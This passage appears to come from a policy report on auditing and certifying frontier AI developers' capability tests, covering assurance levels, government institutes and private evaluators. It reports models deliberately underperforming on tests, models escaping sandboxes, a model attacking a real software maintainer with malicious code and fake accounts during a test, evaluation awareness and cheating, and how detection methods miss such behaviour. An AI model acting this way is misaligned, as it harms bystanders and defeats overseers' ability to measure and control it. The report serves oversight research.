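| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
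| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; several audit teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI because assessors can already do it. They accept that some other fields would not call something so limited an audit, but consider it a clear improvement on self-assessment. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At that level, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, whereas at AAL-1 they accept most of the company's statements without checking them.

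Audits that provide more confidence cost more. The researchers estimate a range from perhaps $300,000 for the cheapest AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year at the top two levels, though they call this estimate very uncertain. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

For capability tests, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests and reports whether it found a dangerous ability, which gives a second opinion on the model. At AAL-2, it also repeats a sample of the developer's tests and checks that the developer ran them as described. A certificate for the developer's own testing would therefore need at least AAL-2.

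### Does deeper access find more?

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside audits of leading proprietary models had mostly relied on black-box access. They argued that auditors with this access could try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and so would miss rare failures, and that they couldn't examine a model separately from its filters. A developer that knew the test questions could also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Some developers have since become more open, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.6 Sol.

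*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) reviewed techniques but did not measure how well auditors perform with different kinds of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that black-box tests are the necessary minimum. These tests show how a system behaves, and an auditor can use them on any model without understanding its inner workings. The two positions are compatible, since the second paper also discusses when auditors need more access.

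The UK's AI Security Institute later tested this question with two partner organisations. In their experiment, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on at least one test. The other three did not, but two of them had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe.

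In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but they could not train the models. Two of the five models were deliberately underperforming. The investigators classified one of the five correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the other three was underperforming, and they called Cedar, the code name for one of the two that were, "the only model that should be deployed".

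Black-box methods caused most of the errors. The investigators looked for suspicious improvements when the prompt changed, but honest models often improved just as much, sometimes in response to irrelevant text. Prompting did help them catch the other underperforming model, Oak, which gained 8 percentage points on the hacking exercises.

The white-box evidence was better. The investigators had built probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's activations. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also gave high readings when an honest model used double negatives, and they didn't work on Oak, so the investigators didn't rely on them.

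In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each test they tried, they trained a model repeatedly on a single correct worked answer. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team's confidence that it was underperforming went from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they ran out of time to train on the hacking exercises, the only test on which Oak was holding back, and wrongly changed their verdict on Oak. They ended with two correct verdicts out of five. Later analysis showed that training on one hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

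The difference between one correct verdict and two is too small to mean much, especially since the team had already studied the same models for 160 hours. The more useful finding is that training on a single worked answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models on the tests where they held back. A certifier of capability tests mainly needs an accurate score, which it can get without proving that a model was sandbagging.

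The method can exaggerate how much a model was hiding. One honest model gained 10 points on the science questions, and Oak gained 35 points when it had been hiding only 13. The method also requires a correct example of the task itself, since training on other tasks had no effect on Oak. Someone would have to supply a correct answer to a hazardous question for a biological weapons test, and nobody may be able to write a correct answer for an open-ended research task.

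The experiment was also small. One team of investigators took part, both underperforming models came from the same base model, and all the tests had clear right answers. The models underperformed because they were directly trained to, a method a dishonest developer might use. A model that underperformed for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning, or might resist the training that worked here.

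Another experiment suggests that more access does not automatically help. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models with hidden habits, such as flattery or secret political loyalties. The investigator identified the habit in 35.5% of its attempts through ordinary chat. The best tool, which had another AI write many varied texts for the target model to continue, raised this to 58% without access to the models' internals. Tools that used activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models and made almost no difference on another group. The investigator was a fairly small AI model looking for habits, so skilled people searching for hidden abilities might get more out of the same tools.

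White-box methods are also improving. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that altering a model's activations, without changing its weights, recovered as much hidden ability on multiple-choice tests as fine-tuning did. However, an adjustment that worked against one way of hiding ability did not work against another.

On this evidence, a certifier with limited bargaining power should ask for fine-tuning access and enough time to use it before asking for a full view of the activations. The summary of AAL-2 access doesn't mention fine-tuning by name, so an agreement at that level should explicitly include it.

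### Theft, trade secrets and hazardous details

Developers most fear theft of the weights, because a thief could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Deep access can also expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that an evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Test transcripts may include details about pathogens or ways around safeguards. Supervising visitors also takes up company experts' time.

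The Frontier Model Forum concludes that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, and should first show that they can keep it safe. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but a developer that decides alone what is necessary could withhold logs that would embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes over access quickly. If a company still refuses access without good reason, they want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

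Most of the proposed safeguards come from other industries. Auditors can read sensitive documents on site, using the company's own monitored computers and temporary accounts that record every file they open. In mergers, companies share secrets with a "clean team" whose members have no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A developer can also give summaries to all the auditors, show hazardous transcripts to only a few specialists, and publish a redacted report. The AI Security Institute already divides its staff into groups that see only what they need, and uses code names for companies and for each pre-release test.

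Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably keep the risks under control. Their case rests largely on precedents from other industries, which are imperfect comparisons because leaked financial accounts harm a company for a time, whereas stolen weights can't be recalled. That difference is a strong argument against handing out copies of the weights, but a much weaker one against supervised work on the developer's premises.

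When an assessor works on the developer's systems, the developer may see the test questions and could train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals for secure access protect only the developer. In some, the developer must read and approve all the assessor's code. The AI Security Institute asks developers to guarantee that they won't log its tests, but it has to trust them to comply.

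Secure enclaves could reduce the need for trust. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer and the assessor first check a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The developer then sends in its secret model weights, and the assessor sends in its secret test questions. The enclave runs only code that both have approved and releases only the results they agreed on. The protection holds as long as the chip maker and the company that runs the computer don't conspire to break it.

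An early trial involved Anthropic and the UK institute. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in place, but it used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues went further with a pilot on a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using a private set of questions that no model had ever processed. AVERI, an auditing research institute, handled the questions and judged the answers. Most of the pilot's researchers work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software.

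The pilot left some of the trust problem unsolved. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and also provided the service that verified the enclave's fingerprint. AVERI could not inspect all of the code because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering work, but it accepted the arrangement. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing power. The pilot also ran a lightweight model on a single graphics chip, and the researchers have yet to extend the method to the largest models, which need many connected machines.

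## Government institutes as certifiers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested unreleased models for years, but only with the developers' consent. The EU AI Office has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026. All three exist mainly to assess models themselves rather than to vouch for developers' tests. The EU office comes closest to having the information needed to do the latter.

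### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government created the AI Security Institute in November 2023 within its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament passed no law to establish it, so it can't compel a company to hand over a model. Companies submit models voluntarily, often before release, and the institute concentrates on those it expects to match or surpass the best existing ones. It treats the computing power used in training as one sign of this, and acknowledges that it could miss other risky systems.

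The institute tests whether a model can help with chemical or biological attacks, break into computer systems or carry out long tasks on its own. It also tests how easily users can get round the model's safeguards, and studies effects on society such as the manipulation of people's beliefs.

The institute plans to test in tiers. A model first gets quick automated tests. If these show a worrying improvement over earlier models, staff tailor the elicitation to the model and bring in some expert red teaming. Only a large jump or a troubling result at that stage leads to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. This saves experts' time, but if weak prompts fail to reveal an ability in the first round, no expert will look for it. How well the quick tests predict the results of the thorough ones is, for the institute, an open question. A certifier that worked this way could find out by running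 the thorough tests on a few models whose quick tests showed nothing worrying.

The company also decides what access the institute gets, including whether it can use a helpful-only version or train the model further. The institute publishes only some of its results. Its first published results, in 2024, covered four models without naming them, and it has since published named results for others. It also gives away Inspect, the software it writes its tests in, so outsiders can examine that software even when the test questions are secret.

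One of the institute's stated purposes is to verify companies' claims about their models, which it does mostly by running its own tests. If its result differs from the developer's, at least one of the tests has missed something, but the difference alone isn't enough to tell which.

The institute has said from the start that it is not a certifier. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the goal was not to designate any system as "safe". The institute's later remark that the science was too immature also concerned the safety of whole systems. Neither statement rules out a narrower certificate for the quality of a test, but the institute doesn't offer one.

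### CAISI and its agreements with developers

CAISI, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its present mandate in June 2025, according to NIST, and its name has since changed to include "super intelligence", making the acronym CAISSI. Like its British counterpart, it has no statute of its own. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill would write it into law and have its director license private auditors.

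Developers submit models to CAISI under voluntary agreements, and CAISI tests them for national security risks before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Biden administration set up this process. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

According to the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and looks for back doors in models from rival countries. The mandate doesn't mention reviewing or certifying developers' own tests. CAISI influences those tests indirectly, through guidance such as NIST AI 800-2 and its help with voluntary industry standards.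 It might therefore be more useful writing the standard that a certifier applies than doing the certifying itself.

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited press reports that CAISI had removed documents about the agreements from public view. Unless the terms are public, outsiders cannot check how much access the testers get or whether a company may block publication.

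### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which added a second voluntary route. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking ability and required them to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models cross it.

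A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

This review can't replace a certificate. It covers only hacking, and it ends with a decision about the model's capability, without any finding on the developer's tests. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or government clearance before release. A company can decline to take part and still release its model.

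The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the work. It gave the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the review might build on CAISI's existing evaluations. CAISI has a part in the review, but *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has taken a key role. The NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies.

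Rozen (2026) noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials finished the framework on time but didn't explain which metrics they would use or how they would report results. According to The Next Web, the government has classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself, which is unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework.

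The reasons for keeping test questions secret apply much less to the rules of the review. A customer who learned that the NSA had not designated a model could not tell whether the model had fallen below the threshold, been given a weak test or never been reviewed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises an arrangement in which the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The proposed remedy is to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

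The proposal would add a second expert opinion without exposing secrets. But the centres' main customer is the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so although they could readily contradict a developer, they would find it harder to contradict the agency that pays them.

### Who directs the American testers

Soon after the order, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, urged the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna sent questions to Lutnick in August.

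CAISI still publishes some of its work. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes draft guidance from November and assessments of three Chinese models released since June (GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3), but no comparable assessment of a new American model. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November, therefore goes slightly too far in stating that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. However, CAISI no longer publishes what it finds about propaganda and censorship when it assesses Chinese models, according to press reports that Khanna cited.

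For certification, an institute that reports publicly on foreign competitors but not on domestic developers is worse than one that publishes nothing. It can't assure the public about the domestic developers, however good its private work is.

CAISI has also lost two directors in a year. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the post for four days in April, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed his departure on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. The director of NIST has filled in since.

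In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science and technology adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report in The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally.

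Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both predictions could come true, but the pause in publication has already shown that political officials can decide what the public learns from CAISI's tests.

The Super Intelligence Force sits above these arrangements. Trump announced the task force at the start of October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it had commissioned a study from the president's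 science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models.

The force is a policy body and does not test models. In December it agreed deadlines with the six companies that had promised to hire auditors. Each company must also form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January, as Stan reported. These promises concern a company's own organisation, and none requires it to show the force how it tested a model. In November the administration still had not explained how it would monitor compliance with the underlying accord.

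### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and its powers come from the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in US state laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, so the office does not need an invitation to learn of a model.

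Under Article 92, the office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

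These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties. Models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, dealt mainly with the timetable for high-risk AI systems. It also proposed to extend the office's supervision to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it did not propose to weaken Article 92. By early December 2026, the evaluation power had been in effect for four months, which is too short a time to judge it by results.

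The office's access to developers' own testing could matter as much as its right to run tests itself. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Before demanding access to a model, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise to send the office a report on each model, explaining how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities and how the results compare with human baselines. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the office can ask for more.

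Five samples are enough to show an official what a test looks like but not to find most errors. If the developer's grading is wrong in 10% of the transcripts, the chance that five random transcripts contain no grading error is 0.9^5, or 59%. With 50 transcripts, that chance falls to about 0.5%. The office would also need a way to confirm that the developer drew the samples at random.

The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Developers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways, so the evidence they give the office may be much less uniform.

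The EU AI Act doesn't create a certificate for general-purpose models. Some high-risk AI systems need a formal conformity assessment and a CE mark, the label showing that a product meets EU rules, but general-purpose models get neither. If the EU's AI Office examined a developer's tests and found them adequate, it would probably take no further action. The Act also protects trade secrets and doesn't oblige the office to publish an evaluation, so customers might never learn of it.

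### What the institutes' tests have added

The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December 2024. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best other model it tried solved 35%. The British institute used tasks suited to a "cybersecurity apprentice", of which o1 solved 36% and the best other model solved 46%. OpenAI reported in its system card that o1 solved 46% of high-school-level challenges and 13% of professional ones.

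All of these figures may be accurate for the tasks behind them, and o1 led by only four challenges in the American institute's tests. But a certifier checking OpenAI's work could not have taken either institute's score as the right answer, because the institutes disagreed about whether o1 was ahead of other models. They also warned readers not to treat their findings as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release.

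CAISI contradicted a developer more directly in 2025, when it found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first believed that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day and described the episode in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI was testing the product's security, not its dangerous abilities, but its work showed the value of testers who don't share the developer's assumptions.

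An institute can also keep measuring after a developer's test has become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge the company gave it from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, so the benchmark could not measure the limit of the model's ability. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute set the model a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average.

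With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute also pointed out that the simulated network had no active defenders. Officials still learned something from the test that they could not have learned from Anthropic's perfect score.

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because anyone with enough computing power can run it. In July 2026, the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna quoted their finding that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Developers of closed models can restrict this kind of scrutiny, and most leading American models are closed.

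### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

The AI Security Institute has had a serious failure of its own. During one of its hacking tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published an account in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and said no harm had resulted.

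The model had internet access during the test, and its cyber safeguards were off, as they often are in capability tests. Without them, it is much more important that the model can't reach anyone outside the test. OpenAI's models had escaped from their sandbox in the same month, and Khanna wrote that Kimi K3 got onto the open internet during a third party's test in August. A company, a government institute and another outside tester had all lost control of a model within weeks, so this evidence doesn't show that government testers contain models more reliably than the companies they would certify.

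The institute then replayed the scenario under different conditions. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when staff asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful, so testers can't rely on a model's stated judgement to protect bystanders. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also mentioned more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

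In its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both reviews are useful, but they came from the organisation that ran the test and the company that built the model. A certifier should have someone independent of both examine such a failure.

A government institute would also need controls in place before a test starts. Someone outside the testing team could approve the isolation of the test computers, and a separate monitor could have authority to stop a run. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratories, already requires them to halt work that has gone wrong, look for the cause and correct it. A government institute could seek accreditation under that standard, as a private laboratory would. The institute deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result and investigating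 it further, but it did so voluntarily.

### Independence from companies and from politicians

Because the institutes are publicly funded, they have no sales targets that depend on keeping developers happy, and a developer can't pressure them by threatening to take its business to a more lenient tester.

Access to secret information about threats may matter even more, because private assessors rarely have it. An institute with that access could judge whether a developer's harmless laboratory questions resemble the real obstacles to making a weapon. This is one of the hardest parts of a capability test to check, and the ability to check it is governments' strongest claim to a role in certification.

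That claim is weaker in Britain and the United States, where the institutes depend on developers' goodwill for access. A developer that disliked a report could give the institute less time with the next model, or a less useful version of it. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a "constructive partner" to developers. Partnership helps to get flaws fixed quickly, as OpenAI's response to CAISI showed, but a certifier must sometimes refuse to sign, even if that damages the relationship. The EU office can refuse more easily because a developer that withholds access risks a fine.

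Governments also want their own AI industries to succeed. CAISI's mandate makes it the industry's main point of contact in the US government. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure US dominance of international standards. Foreign customers would therefore have reason to doubt its certificate for an American model. The British government gave its institute its present name in February 2025, and on the same day it signed a memorandum with Anthropic about using the company's AI in public services. The memorandum made the British state a prospective customer of a company it was testing, though it doesn't show that anyone influenced a test. The European Commission also promotes AI at home, but most of the developers its AI Office supervises are American, so the office is more likely to face complaints that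 it is too harsh than too lenient.

Joint testing by several countries would offer some protection against political interference. The White House paused CAISI's public reports in June, but the British institute published its account of Mythos 5 in October. If two or three institutes tested the same model and each kept the right to publish, no single government could suppress the result. The arrangement would still be fragile because, without legal backing, a foreign institute sees only what the developer chooses to share, and the developer's own government may press the company to share less.

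## Non-profit evaluators, commercial firms and rival developers

Like the British and American institutes, private evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Brundage and colleagues report that the two sides almost always negotiate their contracts case by case and keep them confidential. METR has published many of its terms, so its engagements are the best guide to how much a developer controls.

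### From invitation to published report

The developer decides whom to invite, which version of the model to supply and how long the evaluator gets. Before releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of access through its API, which programmers use to send requests to a model. That is half the time considered appropriate under the EU's code of practice. METR (2026) ran five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it was not checking Anthropic's compliance with any threshold in the company's policies.

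An evaluator may keep control of its methods within the agreed subject. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose how to test it. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters and supplied a helpful-only, or "railfree", version of the model.

SecureBio received several versions of the model and published results for the one it was told was representative of the version OpenAI planned to launch. An evaluator working through an API can do little to confirm such a statement. Brundage and colleagues list other practical problems: developers update models during an evaluation, substitute weaker ones without notice when their servers are overloaded, and set usage limits so low that tests take too long. A certifier would need the developer to freeze one version for the whole engagement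 and identify it in writing.

The developer usually sees the report before the public does. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". For Opus 5.5, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

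METR had better terms when it published two further reports on Anthropic in November. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether the findings depended on the missing material. That right is more useful to readers than an informal understanding because it lets them learn where the gaps are.

Readers have no such protection if an engagement never leads to a public report. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessors without naming them, according to Brundage and colleagues, so outsiders can't ask those assessors what they found or whether they were free to publish it.

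### The main evaluators

METR concentrates on what models can do without human help, especially in software and AI research. It also reviews developers' own risk reports. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. Twelve involved the developer (OpenAI, Anthropic or both). METR did the other three, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. It accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it free use of their models.

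Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. Transluce specialises in white-box methods, and SecureBio in biological risks. The commercial firms Gray Swan and Haize Labs mostly try to get round models' safeguards, as does the non-profit FAR.AI. Their work shows whether a safeguard holds, but not whether the developer measured the underlying ability correctly.

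The consulting firm Accenture, a much larger company, has now joined them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, but judging a virology test requires different, specialist knowledge.

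AVERI differs from all of these because its main purpose is to promote auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, works there. AVERI helps develop the rules and methods auditors would use, and it took part in the secure-enclave pilot with Google.

A certificate covering biology, hacking and autonomous research would probably need several of these organisations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do themselves. One organisation would still have to take responsibility for the whole certificate, or a weakness between two specialists' areas could go unnoticed.

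### What evaluators learn from their own tests

SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a specialist can add. The model beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of them. It scored 68% on a test of biology that only a handful of specialists know, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. SecureBio also gave models an automated task related to screening DNA orders. The railfree version set a new record, while the version intended for launch refused to do the task.

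SecureBio tested the model's safeguards after OpenAI had released it to a limited group. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. SecureBio published this unfavourable result even though it needs OpenAI's permission for future tests, so dependence on a developer's goodwill doesn't always stop an evaluator from publishing criticism. This one case doesn't show how often other evaluators soften their findings.

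None of these results certifies OpenAI's own biology testing. Even if OpenAI and SecureBio had obtained matching scores on the same questions, both could have missed an ability that the questions don't cover.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was less conclusive because the result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. When METR left out the attempts in which the model cheated, it estimated 71 hours for the longest task the model could complete, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because few of the long tasks were left. METR concluded that none of its estimates was a robust measurement.

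It nevertheless judged that Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, but it depended on OpenAI's own measurements. An evaluator asked to certify those measurements would have to check them.

METR had already started asking developers for more than access to a model. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" of claims that, if false, could make the test results misleading. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence in the results. A developer's answers can reveal things that no test would, but they can also give an evaluator unjustified confidence if they are false. METR looked for a way to check such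 answers when it reviewed Anthropic's evidence later that year.

### METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's evidence

In its Summer 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that argument and the evidence for it. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels.

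The work began on 20 August 2025 and ended with publication on 28 October. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report, an internal critique of it by its own staff, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist. Several items bore directly on capability testing:

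- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the relevant abilities.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training.
- METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.

METR then asked for more detail on five subjects: how accurate Anthropic's monitors were, a "deceptive" persona that appeared in early versions, the growth in computing power between models, whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had reported a concern. Anthropic answered all five, and METR mentions no outright refusal. However, METR could not directly verify the computing estimates, and it may not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

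The question about training pressure produced the most useful result. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide its intentions, and reading its reasoning becomes a poor way to detect them. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could hardly have discovered this by testing the finished model, because the evidence was in Anthropic's training records.

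METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether the answers were true. Anthropic let it contact volunteers and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on a large company, because the employee might not have known about a problem in another team.

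METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier draft of its review had listed six significant and seventeen minor issues, and Anthropic had dealt with many of these by revising its report.

Two of the minor issues concerned how well Anthropic had measured the models' abilities. The published tests of Opus 4 didn't include very expensive forms of elicitation, such as running the model 1,000 times on a task and taking the most common answer. METR thought such methods might let the model reliably complete software tasks that take a person an hour, although Anthropic had found that it often made clear errors on tasks of more than tens of minutes. METR didn't think this created a sabotage risk, because the methods were impractical and sabotage required much greater abilities. The omission would matter more for a certificate of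 the capability test itself.

Anthropic also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people would then use it less. METR disagreed, because a model might hide its ability in order to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities and wait for a better opportunity.

One significant issue was evaluation awareness. METR thought Anthropic was too confident that its models had not recognised the tests of their behaviour. A model might learn in training to behave differently when tested without writing this down.

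The review had limits that a certifier would need to overcome. METR mostly judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported its argument. It didn't repeat Anthropic's capability tests, so it could have missed an error in how staff ran or scored them. METR had tested the models' ability to do long tasks, but not as part of this review.

An outside review of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, came closer to examining how a developer tests for dangerous abilities. Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained versions of it to be more dangerous in order to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Outside experts, including METR, read drafts of the risk assessment and recommended changes. METR later published its recommendations along with OpenAI's response. An early review can improve a test while there is still time to run it again.

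### The reviews of 2026

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR (2026) found that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

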